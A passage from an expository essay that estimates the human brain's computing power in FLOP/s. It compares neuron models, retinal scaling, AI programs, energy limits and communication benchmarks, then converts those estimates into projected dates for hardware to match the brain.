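Beniaguev, Segev and London expected that a smaller network might do the same job, and released their data so that others could look for one. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents several. Its model has about 20 internal memory values, each of which fades at its own rate. At each step, a small network updates these values by combining them with the new inputs. The model can therefore keep a running record of the past, as a real cell does, and doesn't have to process the same inputs again.

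One version matched the original accuracy with 53,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters, compared with about 10 million for the convolutional network. A second version first adds up the inputs on each dendritic branch, as in the two-layer model of 2003. It reached an AUC of 0.992 with 8,100 parameters, and a smaller variant reached 0.9915 with 5,329. These small models need information about which synapses are neighbours, since the fit worsened when the team ignored the order of the inputs. The team took the success of simple addition within each branch as support for the assumption that inputs on the same branch combine almost linearly.

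The 8,100-parameter version takes 18.3 million FLOP to process half a second of input, or about 37 million FLOP/s. That is a 500th of the computation the seven-layer network uses, though the smaller version has less than a thousandth of the parameters. The table compares the models, counting 550 gate operations per FLOP, the earlier figure for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per cell | Gate operations per second per cell | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ cells |
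|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5,000 to 13,000 | 3 to 7 million | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1.2 million | 700 million | 10¹⁷ |
| Spieler and colleagues, 8,100 parameters | 37 million | 20 billion | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Spieler and colleagues, 53,000 parameters | 110 million | 60 billion | 10¹⁹ |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, seven layers | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 10 trillion | 2 × 10²¹ |

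The last three rows are for the same simulated cell at about the same accuracy, so a better design alone reduced the computation by a factor of 500. In the version that needs the least computation, more than half of the FLOP don't depend on the number of memory values. Most of those are probably used to update synapses at every step, and a program that responded only to spikes might avoid many of these operations. So even 37 million FLOP/s is better evidence of how much computation is enough than of how much is necessary.

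This does not mean the simplest models are adequate, however. When Spieler and colleagues fitted an integrate-and-fire neuron to the same data, its AUC was 0.912. It ranked about 9 per cent of pairs wrongly, ten times as many as the better models, and its error in predicting the voltage was more than three times as large. But Spieler's team suspected that the fitted neuron never reached its firing threshold, so a different fitting method might have produced better results. How complex a model must be also depends on the accuracy required, and Beniaguev's team chose the 0.991 target.

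With 100 memory values, a single unit of this kind could identify two spoken digits and add them. This required a more complex unit than imitating the rat cell did, so it does not show that the cell could do the same. Spieler and colleagues warn against inferring what real neurons can learn from their model, because they trained it with a method that biologists do not consider plausible for a brain.

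### Human neurons

The layer 5 cell came from a rat, and human neurons seem to be harder to imitate. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, compared 12 simulated human cells with 12 simulated rat cells. The study appeared in *PNAS* in 2026. Instead of looking for a network that was large enough for each cell, the researchers trained the same three-layer network on every cell and measured how well it did. Their Functional Complexity Index converts the AUC to a scale on which 0 corresponds to an AUC of 0.999 and 1 to an AUC of 0.9:

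index = log₁₀(1,000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22, which correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997. The network therefore ranked roughly twice as many pairs wrongly for the human cells. This difference is clear, but it can't be converted into a ratio of FLOP/s, and an index 1.7 times as high doesn't mean 1.7 times as much computing power. Both AUCs are above the 0.991 that Beniaguev's team accepted as a good fit, but this comparison is loose because the cell models were different.

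The total area of a cell's dendrites explained 74 per cent of the variance in the index. The gap between the species narrowed when the researchers gave every cell rat synapses, so synapses mattered too. In the human simulations, the current through NMDA receptors rises more steeply with voltage than in the rat simulations, which strengthens interactions between inputs. However, Aizenbud and colleagues cite a study that disagrees about this steeper rise.

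The result does not depend on using three layers. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compared one human cell with one rat cell and found the human cell harder to imitate at every network depth tried. The team has also posted its trained networks, three for each cell, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (*FCI neuron TCNs*), so others can look for ones that need less computation.

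The university's announcement, AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, goes further, describing a human neuron as having "computational capabilities equivalent to those of a deep neural network" and giving distinguishing cats from dogs as an example of what such computations could do. But the index measures only how hard a cell is to imitate, and the announcement reverses the ratio in the same way as the claim about 1,000 artificial neurons.

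Experiments on real cells suggest that human and rodent neurons follow similar rules. Yoon (2024), in *Geometrical determinant of nonlinear synaptic integration in human cortical pyramidal neurons*, measured the threshold at which inputs stop adding up in proportion. This threshold, measured at the cell body, changed linearly with the synapse's distance from the main trunk of the dendrite, and rodent cells showed an analogous pattern. A model might be able to use such a regular rule to set each synapse's threshold from its position, without simulating every channel, but this would cover only one part of what a dendrite does.

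### How well simple models predict real spikes

Simple models have often predicted the spikes of living cells well. In a typical experiment, researchers inject a fluctuating current into the cell body of a neuron in a dish and test whether a model fires at the same times. No model can match every spike, because the cell responds slightly differently each time it receives the same current, so a model should be judged on the spikes that the cell repeats. A review that Carlsmith cites found that simple models predicted 60 to 82 per cent of these spikes for pyramidal neurons, and 60 to 100 per cent for a type of fast-firing neuron.

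These tests leave out most of what the dendrites do, because the current goes straight into the cell body. In 2014, Naud and colleagues tested more of the cell by also injecting current into a dendrite of layer 5 cells. Their two-compartment model, with one compartment for each injection site, matched 72 per cent of the repeatable spikes, close to the 76 per cent that the best models reached with current at the cell body alone. Two electrodes are still a poor substitute for thousands of synapses, and neurons in a dish lack most of the background activity that they receive in the brain.

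A few results come closer to natural conditions. Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) simulated a pyramidal neuron with inputs like those in a living brain. They predicted its voltage with over 90 per cent accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying one nonlinear function to the total. Recordings from living animals supported the detailed simulation, but it did not include the decision to fire. Song and colleagues (2007) did predict spikes, using recordings from the hippocampus of rats performing a memory task. Their model used the spikes arriving from a neighbouring region, and they reported about 95 per cent accuracy. It is hard to know whether the remaining 5 per cent matters without knowing in detail what the hippocampus does with its neurons' spikes.

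The same problem affects every result of this kind. Carlsmith compares it to predicting the volume, common sounds and turn-taking of a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. Requiring exact spike times can also be too strict. If the brain mostly uses the number of spikes over a short period, a model with the right rate is good enough even if each spike comes a few milliseconds early or late. Carlsmith guesses that rates are enough in many cases but not all. Some sensory systems clearly use precise timing.

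In some small circuits, researchers know enough about the task to judge which details matter. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons in the stomach produce the rhythms that control its muscles. Single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley models reproduce these rhythms well, and very different settings of the cells and synapses can produce almost the same rhythm. But Marder, who studies this circuit, pointed out that its biological details also help it move smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models cannot do. In locusts, the dendrites and cell body of a neuron that helps the animal avoid collisions appear to compute logarithms, multiplication and addition. A program could do these operations directly, so complicated biology can perform a calculation that takes little computing.

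Limits on the information a neuron receives and transmits don't prove that its computation is simple, although several experts took them as a sign that it is. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second timed to the nearest millisecond, a neuron receives about 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second. Its output may carry only about ten. But even a short input can require a great deal of computation. Factoring one 800-bit number took about 900 years of processor time, though neurons are unlikely to be solving problems of that kind.

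Carlsmith's best guess is that a Hodgkin-Huxley model for every neuron, at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, is more than the brain's tasks require. He relies on the success of simpler models, the argument from the shape of dendrites and the opinions of several experts. He still treats dendrites as probably the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions need. Later work by Spieler and colleagues weakens the case for 10²¹ but does not bring the estimate down to his figure. Their least demanding model still needs about 30 times as much computation as Hodgkin-Huxley if a machine must reproduce the simulated rat cell to the millisecond. If the machine only has to do the brain's tasks, none of these experiments rules out 10¹⁵.

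## Checking the estimate by other methods

Counting synaptic events and modelling firing decisions both depend on a judgement about how much detail matters. If that judgement is wrong, the whole-brain total is wrong by the same factor, however carefully researchers count the cells. Other methods avoid the judgement or make it elsewhere in the calculation. They start from a part of the brain whose function we know, from programs that do human tasks, from the brain's power supply, or from the rate at which it moves information.

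### Scaling up the retina

The retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, processes images before the optic nerve carries them to the brain. Neuroscientists understand the retina better than almost any other neural circuit. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used it to estimate the computing power of the whole brain, and he returned to the method in later work.

He treated the retina as doing two jobs, detecting edges and detecting motion. In his experience with robot vision, a program needed about 100 calculations for each detection. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, the axons of the retina's ganglion cells, and each reports on one patch of the visual field. Moravec allowed ten detections per second for each patch, because people can't distinguish separate images that arrive faster than that. The retina then performs

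10⁶ patches × 10 detections per second × 100 calculations = 10⁹ calculations per second

Moravec took the brain to be 75,000 times as heavy as the retina and rounded this to 100,000, which gives 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

The scaling factor depends on the retina's weight, which is open to dispute. Moravec used 0.02 grams, but Carlsmith notes that Sarpeshkar calculated 0.4 grams from an area of 2,500 square millimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres. At that area, a retina of 0.02 grams would be 0.008 millimetres thick, about the width of a single cell, so Sarpeshkar's weight seems more plausible. Using it would reduce the scaling factor to about 4,000 and Moravec's total to 4 × 10¹².

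Anders Sandberg objected to scaling by size because the retina's tissue differs too much from the rest of the brain. He preferred to scale by the number of neurons. The retina has about 100 million signalling cells with the light receptors and tens of millions without them, so the brain has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so scaling by neuron count underestimates the rest of the brain's computing power. Scaling by synapses gives the highest factor, 10⁵ to 10⁶, and brings Moravec's estimate to between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. This is close to the middle of the synaptic range, but it assumes that computation is proportional to the number of synapses, which is part of what the check should test.

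All of these factors also assume that the retina is typical of the brain. The retina probably learns less than other regions, and it has fewer connections and loops that return signals to earlier cells, which suggests that the rest of the brain does more computation for its size. But Moravec pointed out that vision is so important to survival that evolution may have made the retina unusually powerful for its size. Several retina researchers whom Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to the whole brain.

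The figure of 10⁹ calculations is incomplete because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It can also anticipate where a moving object is going, signal when an expected flash doesn't appear, adjust to different levels of light, and suppress vision while the eye jumps between points. Moravec's rate of ten detections per second may also be too low, since people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second.

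### What networks fitted to the retina add

More recent models are designed to predict the spikes of individual ganglion cells. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer convolutional network on the responses of salamander cells to natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recordings, compared with 0.8 for the consistency of the retina's responses when the same scenes were repeated.

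This network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to predict one second of one cell's activity, but most of that computation analyses the image, and many cells can share one analysis. If 2,500 cells share it, the total rises only to 2.24 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or about 10⁷ per cell, which gives 10¹³ FLOP/s for the retina's million ganglion cells. If ten cells share it, as in a typical experiment, each needs 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s and the retina needs 2 × 10¹⁵. The estimate for the retina therefore varies by a factor of 200 depending on how many cells share the analysis. Carlsmith used the lower figure but says he does not know how to choose the number of cells.

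Batty and colleagues (2017) fitted a network with internal memory to primate retinal cells and captured about 80 per cent of the variance that a model could explain. Their network uses about 10⁵ FLOP for each 0.83-millisecond step, or roughly 10⁸ FLOP/s. If each cell needs its own network, the retina needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | Moravec: 10⁹ per retina | Maheswaranathan: 10¹³ per retina | Batty: 10¹⁴ per retina |
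|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The networks need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as Moravec's method. The functions missing from his estimate may explain some of this, but he also estimated the computation needed to find edges and motion, while the networks are meant to reproduce spikes. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives an example of how much computation a strict target can require. A programmer who tried to imitate the Super Nintendo game console perfectly struggled to make his program run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, although the console ran at about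 3 megahertz. Less exact programs had played its games well on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s.

The networks may also be larger than their task requires. The salamander network takes in black-and-white images of 50 by 50 points. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, takes in 60 times as many values, yet at ten images per second it needs only 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, half as much as the salamander network. It presumably has to find edges too in order to recognise objects. But researchers have tested the retinal networks on only a narrow range of images, and a complete model might need to be bigger. Carlsmith treats the retinal networks as weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

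### Programs that do human tasks

Another method starts with a program that performs a task as well as people do. Dividing the program's FLOP/s by the share of the brain that the task uses gives an estimate for the whole brain. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler applied this method to two systems. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 used 10⁹ FLOP/s to transcribe speech about as accurately as a person. Drexler assumed that this task takes more than 0.1 per cent of the brain's capacity, which puts the whole brain below 10¹² FLOP/s. Google's translation system used 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. If translation takes 1 per cent of the brain's capacity, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹³ FLOP/s.

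These systems are now old, but even with better programs we have to guess what share of the brain does the same task, although we can calculate the program's FLOP/s exactly. Carlsmith shows how much the guess matters by applying the method to EfficientNet-B2. The network names the object in a photograph about as accurately as a person if both get five guesses, and people can recognise about ten images per second, so he starts from the 10¹⁰ FLOP/s the network needs to match that rate. He then has to choose how much of the brain's visual cortex does this work, and how much larger the network would have to be to match people on unfamiliar or misleading images.

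| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visual cortex that classifies images | 10% | 1% | 1% of its first area, V1 |
| Share of the whole brain, by neurons | 0.1 to 1% | 0.01 to 0.1% | 0.003 to 0.03% |
| Increase needed to match people | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| FLOP/s for the whole brain | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

He admits that he more or less invented the factor of 1,000. Recordings give a little support for the shares. In one study of monkeys, what the animal saw explained a substantial part of the activity in only about half of the recorded V1 neurons, and in those it explained about 28 per cent on average. Networks trained to classify images could predict about half of that 28 per cent. Multiplying the three figures gives 7 per cent of V1 activity, more than the 1 per cent in the high estimate.

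But a network can predict a neuron's activity without doing what the neuron does, and the visual cortex does far more than name objects. For instance, it fills in gaps in a moving pattern, and in mice its activity also reflects the animal's own movements. Carlsmith compares estimating the fraction of the visual cortex's work that a network does to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" There may be no correct fraction, so assuming a very small one isn't necessarily cautious.

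### What a current language model shows

A current AI model can provide evidence without any guess about shares of the brain. Mistral Large 4, from October 2026, is an open-weight language model, which means that anyone can download its parameters. It uses 49 billion of them to process each token, a word or piece of a word. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token requires

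2 × 49 × 10⁹ ≈ 10¹¹ FLOP

At 50 tokens per second, the model uses 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is 1/200 of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Very long texts take somewhat more computation per token because the model also has to compare each token with earlier ones.

If the model does a task as well and as quickly as a person, 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s is enough for that task. This conclusion depends on the deadline, but requires no assumptions about synapses, firing rates or dendrites. Someone speaking at a normal pace produces perhaps four tokens per second, which the model can match with 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. For a harder task, the model may need to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In an hour at full speed, it can produce 180,000 tokens using 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the task takes more computation than that, finishing within the hour requires proportionally more FLOP/s.

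The result covers only tasks the model can do. It leaves out training, which takes far more computation than answering a question, and the brain's ability to keep learning from each day's experience. It also leaves out controlling a body, keeping balance, and most of what people do with their eyes and hands. A complete replacement for the brain would need computing power for these as well, and nobody knows how much.

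Dividing the model's 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s by the brain's share for language would bring back Drexler's problem. Such scaling can fail badly, as it does for chess. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes Christiano's 2018 remark that a brain much smaller than an insect's could play chess much better than a human. The essay also estimates that fewer than 50 million parameters are enough for superhuman chess, whereas a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. A human player surely uses more of the brain than that, but mostly because brains did not evolve to play chess. Scaling up from chess would therefore greatly underestimate the brain's computing power, and scaling up from language may have some of the same bias.

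The FLOP/s figure also leaves out how fast the model must read from memory. At one byte per parameter, the model must read 49 gigabytes for each token, or about 2.5 terabytes per second when serving one user. The V100 can do enough arithmetic for 20 copies of the model, but its memory delivers only about one terabyte per second, which is too slow for even one copy. Companies avoid this limit by processing text from many users together.

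### The limit set by energy

A limit on the brain's computing power might also follow from its energy supply. Landauer's principle sets the least energy that erasing information can use. A memory cell holding an unknown bit could be in either of two states, and after erasure it is in one. This reduces its entropy, which measures the number of states a system could be in, by k ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, which relates temperature to energy. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell loses. At temperature T, this means that the cell must release heat of at least

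E = kT ln 2

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses 20 watts at most, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase no more than

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

In 2016, Sandberg published a higher limit, 1.6 × 10²², using 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules as the minimum energy for one bit. The formula gives that value with the base-ten logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm (0.693), so the difference is probably a mistake rather than a disagreement about physics.

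To convert erased bits into FLOP, Carlsmith considers a computer with the brain's power supply and temperature. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least eight bits unless the computer saves an input. Dividing 7 × 10²¹ by eight gives about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Actual multipliers also erase intermediate results, about 500 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which would reduce the limit to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

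The principle applies even more directly to logic gates, because a two-input gate replaces two bits with one and so erases about one bit with each operation. A computer on 20 watts could therefore perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ gate operations per second, or 80 billion for each of the brain's neurons. The seven-layer network that imitates a rat neuron needs 10 trillion gate operations per second, so no conventional computer could run one such network for every neuron in a human brain on 20 watts, however good its transistors became.

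This doesn't prove that the brain does less than the network, because computing doesn't have to erase bits. If a machine adds two numbers and keeps one of them, it can recover the other from the sum, so it has lost no information. In theory, any computation can be made reversible in this way, with a moderate increase in time and memory. Landauer's principle limits how many bits the brain can erase. A limit on FLOP/s follows only if the brain also erases at least one bit, or uses as much energy as erasing one would take, for every FLOP needed to replace the brain.

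The best support for that claim comes from how much energy the brain's parts use. A spike takes about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP in total, and each molecule releases about 25 kT. That is enough energy to erase about 87 billion bits at the theoretical minimum energy per bit, but Christiano estimates that a spike carries only about ten bits. *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation for which Carlsmith wrote, gives a similar example, in which cells move billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Riedel, a physicist, thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit.

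The brain's ATP supply also sets a lower ceiling. At 25 kT per molecule, 20 watts can supply about 2 × 10²⁰ molecules per second. If the brain needs at least one molecule to do the work of a FLOP, Carlsmith's rounded limit is 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Christiano was very confident that it needs at least ten, which makes the limit 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. These limits depend on a judgement about biology, but they reflect how cells use energy much more closely than a limit based on erasing bits does.

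The ceiling of 10²¹ is so high that it rules out few serious estimates. The physicist Jared Kaplan compared this sort of limit to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in an American presidential election. According to notes from Open Philanthropy, he still thought it was useful as an answer to people who say that we have no idea how much the brain computes, or that matching it requires very detailed biophysical simulation. For example, if the argument holds, Markram's figure of 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s for simulating the brain's molecules is hundreds of millions of times too high to be the brain's own computing power.

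### Is the brain near a practical limit?

Evolution strongly favoured saving energy. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020) reports Wolpert's view that, because the brain uses an enormous amount of energy, we should presume it is highly optimised. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell makes the much stronger claim that the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of the limit for a conventional computer of its size, so engineers cannot expect to do much better without exotic technology.

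His argument begins with wiring. A signal needs a minimum amount of energy to pass reliably through each tiny segment of a wire, and Cannell puts this at about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre. This agrees well with the energy that wires on computer chips actually use. If the brain has about a billion metres of axons and dendrites carrying ten bits per second, the minimum is

10¹⁸ nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10⁻¹⁹ joules = 1 watt

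That is about a tenth of the 10 watts that Cannell assumes the brain uses. Less reliable signals could lower the minimum to 0.1 watts.

He then treats each synapse as an analog multiplier. Such a device represents a number by the amount of charge that flows, and random variation in the flow limits its precision. Each extra bit of precision requires about four times as many charged particles. Eight bits require around 100,000 particles, which is close to the number of ions that cross the membrane in a typical synaptic event. Each particle requires at least 0.1 electronvolts, so one multiplication uses at least 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

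If every synaptic event is an 8-bit multiplication, 20 watts can power at most about 10¹⁶ of them per second, a far tighter limit than 10²¹. But measurements of synapses suggest a precision of only two to five bits. Five-bit multiplications need about a 64th of the charge, which raises the limit to nearly 10¹⁸. Cannell chose eight bits partly because artificial networks need roughly five to eight to learn effectively, and he accepts that most synapses have less.

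He finds Carlsmith's median of 10¹⁵ reasonable but thinks the range around it is too wide, because it gives weight to poorly informed estimates and leaves out the energy used by wiring. He also points out that a graphics processor with similar throughput uses about 30 times as much power as the brain. But that comparison can't test an estimate of the brain's throughput, because it already depends on one.

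*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies to Cannell. The dispute began when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. Critics of Cannell's argument object that moving a bit requires no minimum energy in principle, so the energy lost in a wire reflects a limit of engineering rather than physics. A smaller machine would also need shorter wires. And even if each synapse multiplies efficiently, many of the multiplications may be unnecessary, just as engineers can remove much of a large artificial network with little effect on what it does. Cannell answers that he meant conventional computers that erase bits, not reversible or superconducting ones.

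Much of this argument is about how far future computers can improve on the brain, and it matters less for the brain's own computing power than its tone suggests. Six orders of magnitude below 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second is 7 × 10¹⁵, while Cannell's assumptions allow about 10¹⁶ multiplications per second. The units differ, since a digital 8-bit multiplication erases hundreds of bits, but both figures are far below 10²¹ FLOP/s.

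Merkle's *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989) also uses an energy budget to estimate 2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second. In many axons, a spike jumps between gaps in an insulating sheath, about a millimetre apart, and Merkle estimated that each jump takes 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Dividing 10 watts by this energy gives the number of jumps per second. He counted each jump as one synaptic operation, assuming that signals travel about a millimetre between synapses.

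### Measuring communication instead

A computer's processors are useless if data can't reach them fast enough, so another approach compares how brains and computers move information. Traversed edges per second (TEPS) is a benchmark for this. The computer builds a large random network of points joined by links, or edges, and then searches it, and the score is the number of edges it follows per second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats neurons as the points, synapses as the edges, and each synaptic event as following one edge:

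1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

When Grace (2015) announced this result in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, the Sequoia supercomputer held the record, at 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS. The brain's score therefore ranged from about equal to Sequoia's to 30 times as high.

To convert TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared the two measures in eight leading supercomputers and found a fairly consistent ratio of about 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. If the brain has the same balance between calculation and communication, it performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

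That final assumption is hard to justify. The eight machines reflect what engineers wanted to build and could afford at the time, and the ratio of calculation to communication in computers has since changed. AI chips now do so much arithmetic for every byte they read that a sample of them would probably give the same brain a higher score. The benchmark's network also has only about 32 links per point, while AI Impacts gives neurons 3,600 to 6,400. The brain's connections may also be easier to follow, because more of them are local.

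The TEPS calculation also shares inputs with the synaptic estimate, although AI Impacts calls its measure relatively independent of estimates based on computation. The brain's TEPS score is the number of synaptic events per second, so converting it to FLOP/s has the same effect as assigning 500 to 600 FLOP to each event, where Carlsmith assigned 1 to 100. The supercomputers provide a new value for the FLOP per event, but an error in the number of synapses or the firing rate would affect both results equally.

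Christiano suggested comparing how much brains and chips communicate, which doesn't require a synapse count. If a neuron fires about once a second and the timing matters to the nearest millisecond, each spike can arrive in any of 1,000 time slots, so it carries about ten bits. For 10¹¹ neurons, that makes roughly 10¹¹ bytes per second over short distances, and he guessed 10⁹ over long ones. A V100 reads 10¹² bytes per second from its memory and exchanges 3 × 10¹¹ with other chips. Since it communicates more than the brain, one might guess that it also computes at least as much, in which case its 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain.

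Comparing memory instead of communication gives a much higher estimate. At one byte per synapse, the brain stores 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes. Carlsmith calculates that matching this would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which have a combined speed of 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. By these estimates, the brain has less communication than one V100 but as much memory as thousands. Because its proportions differ so much from the chip's, neither comparison is a reliable guide to its computing power.

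### How independent the checks are

The synaptic formula gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Several of the other results fall in or near that range, but agreement is little evidence for the estimate when a method uses the same inputs as the formula.

| Method | FLOP/s or similar operations | Overlap with the synaptic formula |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina, scaled up | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | None, unless scaled by synapses |
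| Networks fitted to the retina, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | None, unless scaled by synapses |
| Image classifier, scaled up | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | None |
| Mistral Large 4, for its own tasks | 5 × 10¹² | None |
| Landauer's principle | at most about 10²¹ | None |
| Cannell's multipliers | at most about 10¹⁶ | Treats each synaptic event as one multiplication |
| Traversed edges | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | Same synapse count and firing rate |

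The checks based on Mistral Large 4 and Landauer's principle are the most clearly independent, because the first uses no facts about the brain and the second uses only its power and temperature. However, the gap between them is too wide to narrow the estimate much. The language model gives an amount of computing power that is enough for a limited set of tasks, while the energy limit is 10,000 times the synaptic formula's highest figure. Both checks are compatible with an estimate of 10¹⁵, but also with estimates of 10¹³ and 10¹⁹.

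Moravec's method is a more useful test because it uses a real piece of brain and could have given a result far outside the synaptic range. Scaling by mass, with the heavier figure for the retina, gives 4 × 10¹², which is a little below that range, and including the functions he left out would raise it. This is some evidence against very high requirements, provided that a machine only has to do the retina's job and not reproduce its spikes.

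The retinal networks are the main evidence for a higher estimate, but they don't independently confirm the 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s from the network that imitates a rat neuron. Both results come from fitting a deep network to a cell's output and counting the fitted network's computation as if the cell required it. For an integrate-and-fire neuron, that method overestimated the computation by a factor of more than 100. If the retinal estimates are too high by a similar factor, their range would fall to between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

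## Turning the ratio into a date

Estimates of the brain's computing power run from about 10¹³ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, even without the extreme figures for simulating molecules. To turn one of them into a parity date, a forecaster needs the current speed of some class of computer and the time that class takes to double in speed:

parity date = base year + doubling time × log₂(required FLOP/s ÷ available FLOP/s)

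The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. In 2026, NVIDIA's Rubin chip performs 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits. Matching a brain of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s takes 25 times as much, or 4.6 doublings, so if chips double in speed every two years, one chip will match it in about 2035. For a brain of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the ratio is a quarter and the logarithm is −2, so the match came two doublings ago, in 2022. NVIDIA launched the H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that year.

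Each factor of ten in the brain figure adds 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years if each doubling takes two years. The leading AI clusters grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, because companies bought more chips as well as better ones. At that rate, a factor of ten takes 2.5 years. The range from 10¹³ to 10²¹ covers 53 years at the slower rate and 20 at the faster one.

The rate at which hardware prices fall can change the date as much as the estimate of the brain's computing power does. Grace (2015) calculated that renting 10¹⁸ FLOP/s cost about $100,000 an hour. To compete with a person paid $100 an hour, that price would have to fall a thousandfold. Prices had long fallen tenfold every four years, so this would take 12 years, until 2027. But AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) reported that prices were now falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. At that rate, Grace's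 date becomes 2045 to 2063.

AI Impacts applied the formula to computing power per dollar and got dates ranging from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future, assuming that hardware improves by 16 per cent a year, the slowest rate it considered. At the fastest rate, 78 per cent, the same inputs give a range from about 4 years in the past to 11 years in the future. After a fuller calculation, AI Impacts estimated a 30 per cent chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25 per cent chance that it would arrive later.

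### Which machine has to match the brain

The date also depends on how much the computer is allowed to cost. Moravec set the limit at $1,000. He argued that nobody would waste a machine costing tens of millions of dollars on work that any person could do, so humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. Grace replied that a machine lasting three years and replacing a worker paid $50 an hour should be worth about $1 million. That budget is a thousand times Moravec's, and it brings the date forward by more than a decade.

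In the table, $1,000 is assumed to buy about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2026, roughly the 16-bit speed of a gaming graphics card near that price. Both dates are based on an assumed two-year doubling time. The cluster has 200,000 H100s, about as many chips as the largest AI cluster had in early 2025, and performs 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

| Brain, FLOP/s | Rubin chips needed | Brains the cluster could run | One chip matches it | A $1,000 computer matches it |
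|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1/400 | 20 million | passed | passed |
| 10¹⁵ | 1/4 | 200,000 | passed | 2033 |
| 10¹⁷ | 25 | 2,000 | 2035 | 2046 |
| 10²¹ | 250,000 | 1/5 | 2062 | 2072 |

The cluster exceeds the first three brain figures but is five times too slow for the last and largest, 10²¹ FLOP/s. A cluster of 200,000 Rubin chips would exceed that figure at 8 bits, where it would perform 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, but not at 16 bits, where it would perform 8 × 10²⁰.

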